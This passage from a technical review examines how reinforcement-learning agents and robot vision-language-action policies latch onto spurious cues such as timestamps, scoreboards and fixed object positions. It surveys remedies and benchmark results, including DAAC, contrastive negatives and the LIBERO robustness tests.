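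An agent can learn a false correlation from its own behaviour and then fail either on a route it never took or in surroundings it could never have seen. Weltevrede and colleagues describe a cross-shaped grid in which four training episodes have different starting points and different background colours, and the goal is always in the centre. An agent that goes straight to the goal needs only one action per colour, so colour predicts the best action perfectly. If the agent also wandered between the arms of the cross, it would take every action with every colour, and the correlation would vanish. The agent's behaviour therefore creates the correlation, as in the T-maze. But the test uses a white background that no training episode contains, so it is out of distribution by any definition. *Deep SPI* (2025) likewise lists out-of-trajectory errors and confounding policy updates as two separate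 problems.

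## How learning rules and objectives favour episode-specific cues

Whether a network comes to rely on a misleading cue depends both on correlations in the training data and on how training changes its weights.

### Many policies fit the training levels equally well

Song and colleagues studied a linear-quadratic regulator, a control problem with linear state dynamics and a quadratic cost that is simple enough to solve on paper. The agent observes the state s twice, once as W_c s and once as W_θ s. The matrix W_c is the same on every level, while W_θ is drawn at random for each level θ. Each observation preserves all the information about the state. The policy is a matrix K that turns the two observations into an action.

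Suppose that the best action is Ps and that there is only one training level. Every policy of the form

K_α = [αPW_cᵀ, (1 − α)PW_θᵀ]

then produces exactly the best action, because W_cᵀW_c and W_θᵀW_θ both equal the identity matrix. With α = 1 the policy ignores the level-specific observation, and with α = 0 it uses nothing else. The training cost is the same for every α. On a new level, only the first part of the policy still works.

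A one-dimensional version shows which of these policies gradient descent finds. Let the state s have variance 1, and let both features, f and g, equal s on the training level. The action is a = w_f f + w_g g and the cost is ½(s + a)², so any two weights that add up to −1 are optimal. The derivative of the expected cost is 1 + w_f + w_g for both weights, so every update changes them by the same amount. If they both start at zero, they both end at −½, and the agent corrects only half of the deviation on a level where g is unrelated to the state. If one weight starts 0.4 above the other, it stays 0.4 above it throughout training.

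A feature's scale also matters. If g = 3s, the same calculation gives g nine tenths of the action and f one tenth. Hermann and colleagues found a similar bias toward larger features in classifiers.

Song and colleagues prove the matrix version for a one-step problem. They assume that the matrices specific to each of the m training levels are mutually orthogonal. After gradient descent from zero weights, the shared observation contributes m/(m + 1) of the required action, or half with one level and about 91% with ten.

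Random starting weights can do more harm, because any part of them that has no effect on the training levels keeps its initial value. For a state of 10 numbers, 1,000 level-specific inputs, ten training levels and starting weights with variance 1, Song and colleagues' formula gives an expected test cost of about 50, compared with 5 for an agent that does nothing. With a variance of 0.01, the expected test cost is about 0.5.

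For the infinite-horizon problem they had no such formula, so they measured the gap between training and test performance, which grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs. Adding linear layers to the policy reduced the gap, even though a stack of linear layers can't express anything that a single one can't.

The architecture also affected how much a network could memorise. When Song and colleagues gave convolutional networks only the level-specific image, the small NatureCNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50. The deeper IMPALA network managed 2 but not 5, and a larger IMPALA failed with 2, so a network with more parameters does not always memorise more.

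A timestamp on a repeated route is redundant in the same way as W_θ s, and minimizing the training cost alone can't stop a policy from relying on it. But the proof covers only a linear policy and a single step, so it doesn't establish how much weight a deep network will give to the timestamp.

### Why value estimates depend on the steps remaining

Value learning can actively push an encoder to represent the cue. Algorithms such as PPO train an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the expected return from each state. The two often share an encoder. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this sharing causes overfitting because the critic needs more information about the particular level than the actor does.

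Their example comes from Ninja, a platform game in Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games with computer-generated levels. Two levels open with the same arrangement of platform and bombs against different backgrounds, and in both the agent should move right. A PPO agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. It receives a reward of 10 at the goal and nothing before. With a discount factor of 0.99, the opening values are

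V₁ = 10 × 0.99²⁴ = 7.86 and V₂ = 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 6.05.

If the encoder gives both openings the same code, the critic's best estimate is 6.95, with a mean squared error of 0.82. If the encoder registers the background colour, the critic can reduce this error to zero. The colour doesn't help the actor, but the actor still receives it if it shares an encoder with the critic.

The same pressure applies throughout a level. The value at k steps from the goal is 10 × 0.99ᵏ, so a stretch of platform 5 steps from the goal has a value of 9.51, while a similar stretch 40 steps away has a value of 6.69. To predict both values, the critic needs the number of remaining steps or some feature of the level that indicates it.

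Raileanu and Fergus plotted a PPO agent's value estimates over a Ninja level. When the agent had trained on 200 levels, its estimates rose almost linearly with the step number. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend and generalised better.

They also trained agents on six training-set sizes, from 200 to 10,000 levels. With more levels, both the test score and the critic's error went up. Their account predicts this, but the result is weak evidence for it, because the lengths of 10,000 levels are harder to memorise than those of 200, and agents would probably generalise better from more levels whatever the critic's error.

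### Separating the actor from the critic

Giving the actor and critic separate networks is the obvious remedy, but Raileanu and Fergus report that earlier attempts to do only this had made training much worse. The actor's own error signal is sparse and noisy, so its encoder had been relying on the critic's. They therefore gave the actor's network a different second task, which was to predict the advantage

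A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected return under the current policy. Their algorithm, Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC), trains the actor's network to maximise

J_DAAC = J_π + α_s S − α_a L_A,

where J_π is PPO's usual objective, S is a bonus for keeping the policy random, and L_A is the mean squared error of the advantage predictions. A separate network learns the values needed to calculate the advantages, and its errors never reach the actor's encoder.

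The advantage usually depends less on the length of a level than the value does. In the Ninja example, pausing for one step has an advantage of −0.079 in the short level and −0.061 in the long one, a difference of 0.018, while the values differ by 1.81. But an action that ends the episode without reward has an advantage of −7.86 in the short level and −6.05 in the long one, so predicting it accurately still requires the level's length. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages helps.

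A second version, Invariant DAAC or IDAAC, also tries to remove temporal order from the actor's code. An extra network, the discriminator, receives the codes of two observations from the same episode and estimates the probability D that the first came earlier. While the discriminator learns to get the order right, the encoder learns to minimise

L_E = −½ log D − ½ log(1 − D).

This loss is lowest when D = ½, meaning the discriminator can only guess. IDAAC subtracts a multiple of L_E from the DAAC objective.

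A timestamp in the code would reveal the order, so this loss directly penalises encoding one. The loss can also remove useful information. If an agent always walks along a corridor from left to right, its location reveals the order just as clearly, so the loss penalises encoding location too. Raileanu and Fergus expect the method to help most in partially observed tasks with goals and episodes of varying length, such as navigation through different layouts.

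The agents trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game for 25 million steps and were tested on the full range of levels. The scores below are averages over ten runs and all 16 games, scaled so that PPO scores 100.

| Method | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-DrAC (alters the images during training) | 118.9 ± 8.0 | 139.7 ± 8.3 |
| Phasic policy gradient (PPG) | 144.5 ± 5.7 | 152.2 ± 5.8 |
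| DAAC | 131.0 ± 6.1 | 162.3 ± 6.2 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 ± 5.9 | 163.7 ± 6.1 |

PPG also separates the actor from the critic, but it periodically trains the actor's encoder to predict values. It did best on the training levels but worse than DAAC on the test levels. This fits the idea that learning values ties the encoder to particular levels.

The adversarial loss, which hides temporal order, added only 1.4 points to DAAC's test score, well within the variation between runs. The Procgen results therefore support the separate networks much more strongly than the adversarial loss.

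Two further comparisons on four of the games tested the parts of DAAC. One kept the separate critic but had the actor's network predict values instead of advantages. The other used a single network to predict both values and advantages. Both did worse than DAAC on the test levels. This is better evidence against value gradients than the trend across different numbers of training levels, because here the training levels were the same.

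### What actor and critic encoders retain

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured what information the actor's and critic's encoders keep. They used mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In PPO agents trained on Procgen, replacing a shared encoder with separate ones for the actor and critic cut the information about the level's identity by 20% in the actor's representation and raised it by 35% in the critic's.

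They explain the split with an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The episode ends when the agent has inspected every part, or earlier if it accepts a defective one. The smallest code that lets the actor choose optimally has two values, "accept" and "reject". The critic's code has to reflect how many parts are left, because each is another chance of reward. But the actor can't tell from the number of remaining parts whether the current one is defective, so the critic's ideal code is useless to it.

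Garcin and colleagues also prove a bound on the difference between an agent's average return on its training levels and its average return on all levels:

gap ≤ √(2D² · I(Z; L) / |L|).

I(Z; L) is the information that the actor's code Z contains about the training level, |L| is the number of training levels, and D is a constant at least twice as large as any value. If the code contains no information about the level, the gap can't be positive. A code that does contain level information doesn't necessarily produce a positive gap, since the decision head may not use that information. Some of this information may also be unavoidable. If one production run has more defective parts than another, even a code that only means "accept" or "reject" contains some information about which run a part came from.

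Their experiments support part of Raileanu and Fergus's account. Agents with separate encoders outperformed agents with a shared one, even when the shared network had four times as many parameters. But adding advantage prediction to the actor did not noticeably change performance. PPG's success is also hard to reconcile with the claim that value learning harms the actor, because PPG trains the actor's encoder extensively on values and still does much better than PPO.

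Garcin and colleagues attribute PPG's success to its large and varied batches of data. Some information about values holds on every level and some is specific to one level, and varied data should favour the general kind. When the researchers enlarged the batches, performance and the actor's information about values rose. Value learning may therefore be harmful mainly when the data come from too few situations.

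The critic still influences the actor when they use separate networks, because its estimates determine the advantages, which shape the policy and hence what the agent observes. After separation, the actor's representation contained 37% more information about values, although it received no error signal from value prediction. Garcin and colleagues found that the observations had become more informative about values, while the actor's encoder extracted about the same share of that information as before.

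### How common situations dominate policy updates

The advantage also weights the actor's updates, and Suau argues that this use of it counteracts policy confounding. A policy-gradient method samples actions and changes the probability of each in proportion to a weight, which can be Q(s, a) or the advantage. Both weights give the same update when averaged over unlimited data, but their updates can differ greatly in a finite batch, because the batch may contain only the most common of the states that share a code.

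Theorem 1 in Suau's paper shows what the advantage does in that case. Let p be the probability, given the code Φ(s), that the agent is in state s and takes action a. Let Q̃ be the average Q-value of all the other state-action pairs with that code, weighted by their probabilities. The value of the code is then pQ(s, a) + (1 − p)Q̃, and subtracting it from Q(s, a) gives

A_Φ(s, a) = (1 − p)(Q(s, a) − Q̃).

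The factor 1 − p reduces the weight of a pair as it becomes more common.

Suau calculates the weights for the version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key. The agent is at location 6, next to the door, and its code contains only the location. If the agent has the key, moving right opens the door and has a Q-value of 1; otherwise, moving right has a Q-value of 0.

| Probability of the best action | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without the key |
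|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.6 | 0.118 | −0.882 |
| 0.7 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.8 | 0.015 | −0.985 |
| 0.9 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

If the weights are Q-values, every successful move right gets the same weight as the first, even after it has become routine. The mistake has a weight of zero, so sampling it doesn't change the policy. If the weights are advantages, the mistake eventually counts more than 160 times as much as the success.

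Even this can't make up for a lack of mistakes, and a near-optimal agent almost never reaches location 6 without the key. At that stage, the small weight on routine successes may matter more, because it makes them less likely to overwrite what the agent learned from earlier mistakes.

Most implementations of PPO normalise the advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. Suau blames this rescaling for PPO's failure in the earlier policy-confounding experiments. For example, in a batch that contains only visits to location 6 with the key, the raw advantage of moving right falls about 50-fold, from 0.305 to 0.006, as the probability of the best action goes from 0.5 to 0.9. After normalisation, it falls only from 1 to about 0.33. In Suau's experiments, PPO did badly with normalisation and well without it when tested from the new start in Key2Door.

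Suau trained agents in Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion, using PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method. With PPO, agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and the altered environments, but those trained on Q-values did poorly in the altered ones. Larger batches helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

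Besides reweighting samples, training on advantages may have prevented the false correlation from forming. In the T-maze, agents trained on Q-values settled on one path for each signal, while those trained on advantages kept using several. When routes vary, the agent's location does not reveal the signal. The experiments do not separate this effect from the reweighting.

Theorem 1 also assumes that the Q-values reflect the full state, which holds when the agent estimates them at least partly from complete runs. A network that estimated Q from location alone could not distinguish an agent with the key from one without it. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments and notes that using the advantage does not guarantee a causal representation.

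### One cluster per episode

Training the encoder separately from the policy avoids these problems but can introduce another. Lesort, Seurin and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised state representation learning with robotic priors*, trained an encoder on camera images of a simulated robot arm. They used four loss functions, called robotic priors, that express simple assumptions about the physical world:

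- Consecutive images should have similar codes.
- The same action should always change the code by the same amount.
- In similar states, the same action should also change it in the same direction.
- If the same action leads to different rewards in two states, their codes should be far apart.

When the training data contained several episodes, the encoder often placed each one in its own region of the code space. Lesort and colleagues point out that none of the four losses pulls episodes together. Two of them, the penalties for the third and fourth assumptions, even favour separation because they include a factor e^(−d²), where d is the distance between two codes. Moving two episodes far apart therefore brings the penalties between them close to zero.

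Lesort and colleagues added a fifth loss that pulls together the codes of a reference position that the robot reaches in different episodes. They tested it on 26 sequences, each showing the robot's other arm in a different position. They measured error as the squared distance between the true hand position in each image and those in its nearest neighbours in the code space. The fifth loss cut this error from 0.28 to 0.078, close to the 0.071 of an encoder trained on the true positions.

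Raffin, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Feature Extraction from Policy Learning*, show that a policy can perform far worse with such an encoder than with an untrained one. They simulated a wheeled robot that had to reach a target whose position changed each episode. PPO agents earned an average reward of 243.7 when given the true positions, 201.5 with an encoder that had random, untrained weights, and −1.1 with an encoder trained on the robotic priors.

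This encoder's code had a correlation of only 0.1 with each of the robot's coordinates, compared with 0.45 and 0.54 for the target's. These correlations suggest that it captured the robot's position less well than the target's, although Raffin and colleagues say that it failed to capture the target's. This pattern is expected when each episode forms one cluster. The target stays still during an episode, so the cluster gives some information about its position, but the robot's movements within the episode are lost.

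### Contrastive objectives and slow features

A contrastive objective trains an encoder to recognise which observations belong together. In the usual version for sequences, the encoder has to match an observation with a later one from the same episode (the positive) rather than with observations from other episodes (the negatives). Any feature that identifies the episode is enough to solve this task, even if it contains no information about the state.

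Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, found this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a maze. Each training episode had a different maze, and the codes formed one tight cluster per maze. The wall layout was enough to pick out the positive almost every time. Ziarko and colleagues therefore took some negatives from other moments of the same episode, where the walls are identical and only the player and boxes have moved. In theory, if all the negatives share the positive's context C, and each observation reveals that context completely, the objective becomes a lower bound on

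I(X; X₊) − I(X₊; C),

where X is an observation and X₊ a later one from the same episode. The second term removes the credit for recognising the maze. Their method beat earlier ones on four of five puzzles.

Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, tested the same remedy on films of a moving dot and of a swinging pendulum. They added visual noise that either changed in every frame or stayed fixed throughout a film. With negatives from other films, the encoder still worked when the noise changed in every frame. But as the fixed noise grew stronger, a simple readout of the dot's or pendulum's position from the code became little better than guessing, and longer films of the dot did not help. With negatives from the same film, the readout was nearly as accurate as one from an encoder trained on the true positions.

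The remedy was least effective when the noise changed over about the length of a film, and it requires each film to cover a wide range of states.

Drawing negatives from the same episode could make the problem worse for an encoder keyed to timestamps. Gulati and Nemenman note that the standard method usually compares frames from different episodes at the same time step. A printed timestamp would then be identical in the positive and all the negatives, so the encoder could not use it to tell them apart. Negatives from the same episode all have different timestamps, so the timestamp would identify the positive perfectly. To rule out both cues, a negative would have to share the positive's background and its timestamp, which is possible only if the data include several runs through the same level. Gulati and Nemenman did not test printed timestamps, but these effects follow from how the two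 methods choose their negatives.

Encoders can also learn to rely on constant features when trained without negative examples. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the code of the next observation instead of the observation itself. Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, consider a common version of the loss that penalises prediction errors, codes that vary too little between episodes, and codes whose components are correlated. An encoder that copies fixed background noise can avoid all three penalties because the noise is perfectly predictable within an episode, differs between episodes and has independent components. In their experiments with a moving dot, encoders trained with this loss worked when the noise changed in every frame but failed when it was fixed, even with a million training sequences.

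*H-JEPA* (2026), which presents a planning system built from several such models, objects that a loss of zero shows only that this encoder is possible, and argues that the objective also favours it. To counter this, the system uses an inverse-dynamics term, which trains the encoder to reveal which action the agent took between two observations. Encoding a fixed background does not help with this, because the background contains no information about the action. Sobal and colleagues had already found that inverse dynamics alone worked well with one dot, but that it captured only what the agent controlled and failed when other dots also mattered.

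Clocks are harder to exclude. *H-JEPA* states that its analysis does not separate a predictable distractor, such as a clock, from the background. An inverse-dynamics term may not help either if the data come from one repeated route, because the time step then determines the action. Collecting data with random actions would remove this dependence.

A feature that stays constant within an episode can be useful. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent must infer which of several tasks it faces from a little experience, and the task often stays the same throughout an episode. *Improving Context-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Supervised Trajectory Contrastive Learning* (2021) therefore trains an encoder to judge whether two short stretches of experience come from the same trajectory. An encoder that ignored everything constant would discard the information that identifies the task.

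## Evidence from games, simulated robots and robot policies

Hüyük and colleagues added the frame counter to Pong themselves, so they knew which cue to remove. In most games and robot simulators, researchers first have to work out which cue an agent has learned to follow, and they may have little evidence except a poor score from a new start state.

### The scoreboard in Sonic

Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding them for moving right, until the agents reached a reward of 5,000. Because the saliency maps had highlighted the timer, the researchers ran two checks. In one, an agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached 5,000. It could therefore meet the training target without seeing the terrain, the enemies or its own character.

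In the other check, they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training and then tested the agents on 11 new levels, from various starting positions. Mean test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for NatureCNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The agents trained with and without the rectangle saw the same levels, so a shortage of levels can't explain the difference. This suggests that the visible scoreboard had been hurting the agents' performance.

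The effect was small, though. Even with the scoreboard hidden, the agents earned about a quarter of what they had earned in training. The two figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that hiding the scoreboard closed 2% to 3% of the gap. Unfamiliar terrain probably accounts for much of the rest, and the clouds and textures were still on the screen. The scoreboard also shows the score and the number of rings, which depend on what the character has done, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from the timer's.

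### Atari games played without looking

Machado and colleagues used an algorithm called the Brute to show how well a memorised sequence can score in a deterministic Atari game. The Brute records the action sequences it has tried and follows the best one so far, occasionally making a random change. It does not learn how to respond to images. Its scores fell sharply with sticky actions.

Sticky actions are a demanding test of a memorised list of actions because they disturb the game throughout. If the emulator applies the 25% chance of a repeat at every frame, a new action takes effect a third of a frame late on average, and one change in 64 comes at least three frames late. These small delays make the game drift away from the memorised one, and the list contains no actions to correct for the drift.

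Researchers commonly begin a game with a random number of idle actions, or "no-ops", up to a limit of 30. These change only the beginning of the game. Researchers learn more from no-ops when they add them only in the test, as in the Pong experiment with the frame counter, because the agent then cannot memorise each start. No-ops also leave the game fairly close to its usual course, so a large drop in performance is harder to blame on unfamiliar positions.

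Starts taken from a human's game differ more from the agent's own play, so they are a harder test but a less specific one. An agent might fail because it relied on a clock or because it has never played from such a position.

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues found that their agents could memorise mazes despite random starts. They also found that the usual ways of adding randomness do not necessarily detect overfitting. The same agents and learning algorithms could perform very differently in tests even when all had earned optimal rewards in training.

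Song and colleagues list this exploitation of determinism as a separate problem from observational overfitting, since an agent that ignores its observations can't be misled by their appearance. The Brute is still a useful limiting case because it shows how high an agent can score in a deterministic game with no information about the state. A high score in such a game is therefore weak evidence about the quality of an encoder.

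### How many starts an agent needs

The lookup-table argument does not establish how many starts it takes before a general rule becomes easier to learn than a separate list for each. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) varied this number by training agents on 1 to 100 random seeds, which determine how each simulated episode begins. They then tested the agents on 100 other seeds.

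The results depended on the task. About ten seeds were enough for Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, agents that received four numbers describing the state did not overfit, but agents that received images clearly did. Five seeds were enough for a simulated arm that throws a ball into a box. When the researchers added four more boxes and told the agent which one to aim for, it overfitted even with 100 seeds. With a single seed in this harder version, test performance rose at first and then fell as training continued, much as it did in the grid worlds of Suau and colleagues.

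To test how much agents could memorise, they also multiplied the reward in different regions of the state space by random factors that were fixed for each seed. Agents trained on one seed learned the random rewards, while those trained on 100 seeds mostly learned the true reward, unless the random factors had replaced it everywhere.

Two further tests on the throwing task are more informative about the start state. In one, the researchers widened the range of starts by multiplying the initial state by up to 100. In the other, they added noise to the trained agent's observations. The table gives average returns on the test seeds, where values closer to zero are better.

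| Training seeds | Usual starts | Starts multiplied by 20 | Starts multiplied by 100 | Noisy observations (variance 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −101.1 | −110.3 | −114.8 |
| 2 | −74.6 | −78.4 | −84.8 | −100.0 |
| 5 | −52.8 | −53.9 | −64.5 | −106.3 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −50.3 | −58.9 | −93.7 |

The number of seeds mattered far more than the range of starts. Even the agent trained on one seed did no worse when the initial state was 20 times as large. But in this task, the seed also sets the box's position, so an agent trained on one seed had only thrown at one target. Its low score probably comes from memorising the throw to that target rather than the start state.

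The noise results are consistent with this. Noise lowered the one-seed agent's performance by about 16 points and the five-seed agent's by 54, as one would expect if the one-seed agent made little use of its observations. The one-seed agent's drop may also have been smaller because it usually missed even without noise, so its performance had less room to fall.

These experiments show that agents memorise when training offers little variety, but they don't identify which cue the agents use or establish how many starts are enough in general. Five starts were enough for one throwing task, and 100 were too few for another.

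### Taking over from another agent

A better test varies only the start state. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) let one trained agent control a simulated robot, then handed control to another agent mid-run. They trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four robots and four types of algorithm. They took five states from each of an agent's 100 best runs out of 200 and used them as start states for other agents. The new agent failed if the robot fell within a set number of steps.

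The next table covers handovers between agents trained with the same algorithm that differed only in their random seed. The first figure in each cell is the failure rate when the original agent continued from its own states, and the second is the failure rate when another agent took over.

| Robot | Soft actor-critic (SAC) | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9% → 38.0% | 0.6% → 60.5% | 3.9% → 81.6% |
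| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.8% → 26.9% | 0.3% → 36.9% | 0.0% → 70.1% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.4% → 32.6% | 0.5% → 19.8% | 0.9% → 56.5% |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.6% → 2.7% | 1.1% → 10.0% | 1.0% → 3.5% |

Lan and colleagues suggest that SAC, an off-policy algorithm like TD3, did best overall because its objective rewards varied behaviour, but its agents still settled into a narrow set of states. Results varied widely between agents, with a standard deviation of 34 points for SAC on the humanoid. The ant's results were hardly affected, presumably because its four legs make it hard to tip over.

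The fourth type of algorithm trained agents to withstand small errors in their observations, but these agents coped no better overall. On Walker2d, they fell in 76.2% of cases when one took over from another. Training an agent to withstand small errors therefore does not guarantee that it can act from states far from those it reaches itself.

Posture is a more likely factor in the failures than a timestamp, which probably plays no part because the standard observations for these robots contain no clock. Lan and colleagues saw that each agent held the robot's upper body in its own fixed posture, so an agent taking over had to correct the previous agent's posture before it could run normally. On a two-dimensional map of the humanoid's states, the states of six agents barely overlapped, even when the agents had trained with the same algorithm.

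SAC agents also assigned lower values to unfamiliar humanoid states. The average value was 590 for states from their own runs. For states from other SAC agents, it was 305 where the takeover succeeded and 103 where it failed.

The researchers used these estimates in a remedy called Self-Trajectory Augmentation, which they applied to SAC:

1. During training, the agent stores states from its own past runs that led to high rewards over the next 50 steps.
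2. Some episodes then begin from a stored state instead of the usual start.
3. To choose that state, the algorithm draws several promising candidates and picks the one with the lowest current value estimate, which tends to be the least familiar.

With the same three million steps of experience, this cut the humanoid's failure rate from 38.0% to 5.8% after handovers from ordinary SAC agents, and from 48.8% to 10.0% after handovers from PPO agents. Return from the usual start did not fall. Much of the improvement came from step 3, since picking stored states at random reduced the 38.0% rate only to 19.7%.

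An alternative that took more compute was to start some training episodes from states reached by other trained agents. Using 16 other agents cut the failure rate to 13.2%, but using only one raised it to 55.7%, perhaps because the learner overfitted to that agent's runs.

### Robot policies and moved objects

These studies predate the controlled experiments on policy confounding and recognition regret, and they used small networks that learned from reward. Since 2025, researchers have run similar tests on vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. These models often have billions of parameters, and most learn by imitating recorded demonstrations.

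Many robot policies are trained and compared on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects start in slightly different positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed one aspect of the tasks at a time. Two well-known models, OpenVLA and π0, succeeded in over 90% of standard trials but in none when the objects were moved to different places. π0's successor, π0.5, succeeded in 38% of trials with moved objects on one of the four groups of tasks.

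When the researchers moved an object, the policies still made the arm reach for the object's old location. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still went through the motion of grasping it. Replacing the instruction with a string of random letters barely changed the movement.

The main position test is harsher than a small shift because it swaps objects' starting regions, so another object may sit where the target used to be. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) also ran the benchmark's less familiar test, which slides only the target object, in 7 cm steps. They compared π0.5 with their own model, RageVLA. The table excludes episodes that no policy could have completed, for instance because the object was out of reach.

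| Change to the target object | π0.5, along one axis | π0.5, along the other | RageVLA, along one axis | RageVLA, along the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 91% | 92% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 14 cm | 60% | 61% | 88% | 94% |
| 21 cm | 40% | 19% | 91% | 84% |
| 28 cm | 11% | 8% | 87% | 55% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 0% | 83% | 52% |

On the same tasks, π0.5 completed every unmodified episode but only 19.5% of those in which objects had swapped places. It still succeeded about nine times in ten after a shift of 7 cm, which it could hardly do by replaying a fixed path. It seems to adjust its movements near the familiar location but not further away. Zhou and colleagues had reported that even small offsets caused failure, but they gave distances in undefined units. Singh and Kanjilal converted those units and put the point at which OpenVLA and π0 fail completely at about 14 cm.

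RageVLA trained on about 133,000 simulated demonstrations, in which nearly every object stood somewhere new. It receives a list of the objects and their positions as well as camera images. When Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions in this list but left the images unchanged, success in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. The policy evidently relied on the listed positions rather than a remembered layout.

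π0.5 had neither the varied demonstrations nor the object list, so the comparison doesn't show which of them made the difference. The authors work for the company that built RageVLA, and they report one training run, all in simulation. The results still show that a policy can solve most of the displaced episodes that π0.5 failed.

Moved objects remain difficult for other recent models. In *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), a new policy completed 98.4% of the original LIBERO tasks but only 8.8% when object positions changed. Only one of the methods compared in the paper exceeded 21% after these changes.

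### Replay as a yardstick

*Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (Wang, 2026) describes the closest robotic counterpart to the Brute. Replaying the nearest recorded demonstration, without reacting to anything during the episode, succeeded in 70% of LIBERO episodes. A policy can therefore succeed in most of these episodes with very little information about the scene after its first choice.

Wang also tested a policy that looks up actions in a memory of demonstrations and then corrects them. When every object moved by 6 cm, its success fell from 92.9% to 53.5%. SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model with no such explicit memory, fell from 79.0% to 35.9%. The two drops, 39 and 43 points, did not differ significantly. One would expect similar drops if SmolVLA had stored its demonstrations in its weights, but they don't prove that the two policies share a mechanism.

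*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) gives more direct evidence for another family of robot policies, diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. According to the paper, these networks in effect find the training image closest to the current one and recall the actions paired with it. When given photographs of cats and dogs, the policy still output an action sequence from its training data.

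### When the arm starts in a different pose

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change, including changes to the robot arm's initial pose. According to *OFlow* (2026), the benchmark contains 10,030 task variants and perturbs the arm's joints at random. The layout variants either add unrelated objects or move the target. The table shows success rates for five of the models and the average for all ten.

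| Model | Original tasks | New arm pose | New object layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.1% | 31.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 6.6% | 70.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 37.2% | 77.1% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 36.7% | 76.5% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 50.3% | 34.3% |
| Average of all ten | 90.6% | 30.5% | 60.9% |

The policy could be using the arm's pose to track progress, because in the demonstrations the pose shows how much of the movement is complete. A new starting pose would then mislead the policy in the same way as a clock that starts at the wrong time. But a new starting pose also gives the wrist camera an unfamiliar view and requires a different first movement, and the benchmark doesn't separate these possibilities.

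π0 succeeded in 70% of the layout variants here but in none of LIBERO-PRO's position tests. One reason is that the 70% includes scenes with added clutter, which π0 and several other models mostly ignored. Moving the target caused a much larger drop.

Fei and colleagues also replaced all the camera images with black frames, and success fell to nearly zero, so none of these models simply plays out a fixed list of actions. When they blacked out only the external camera, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials using the wrist camera.

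More recent policies cope better with a new arm pose. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports an average of 60.35% for six models under the benchmark's robot changes, but it describes these as changes of appearance or embodiment, so the comparison with the earlier 30.5% is uncertain. *StellaVLA* (2026) gives the policy a structured demonstration as input. This improved success by 14.7 points over a comparison model when the arm's initial state changed, but by only 0.1 points when the objects moved. The paper attributes the smaller gain to spatial relations in the demonstration that no longer matched the scene.

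A third model, in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), fell by 21.3 points to 67.3% under layout changes. The paper attributes the drop to the limited ability of the model's action head to adapt to placements outside the training data. If that is right, the drop is what Hüyük and colleagues call decision regret, but establishing this would require retraining the action head on a frozen encoder.

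### How far the comparison with imitators carries

The demonstrations for most of these robot policies already contained the correlation, as they did for the network that learned from the brake light. An object nearly always stood in the same place, so its usual location predicted the right movement. A robot that never acts during training also has no early mistakes to learn from, unlike the DQN agents whose large memories protected them in the grid worlds.

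Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, define a spurious correlation as a statistical dependence in the training data between the expert's actions and factors that have no causal effect on those actions. They report that OpenVLA's action predictions became 36% worse when they moved a light and 32% worse when they moved a drawer handle. The light fits their definition, but the handle is a more doubtful example because its position can matter to a robot that has to use the drawer.

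The same reservation applies to the benchmarks. An object's position is part of the state, and a policy should respond when it changes. However, the policy may infer the position from the familiar scene instead of detecting the object. An arm that reaches for a missing bottle is good evidence of this fault. A lower success rate alone doesn't establish it, because a policy may locate the object correctly and still lack a movement that reaches it.

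### Misleading cue, unfamiliar state or harder task?

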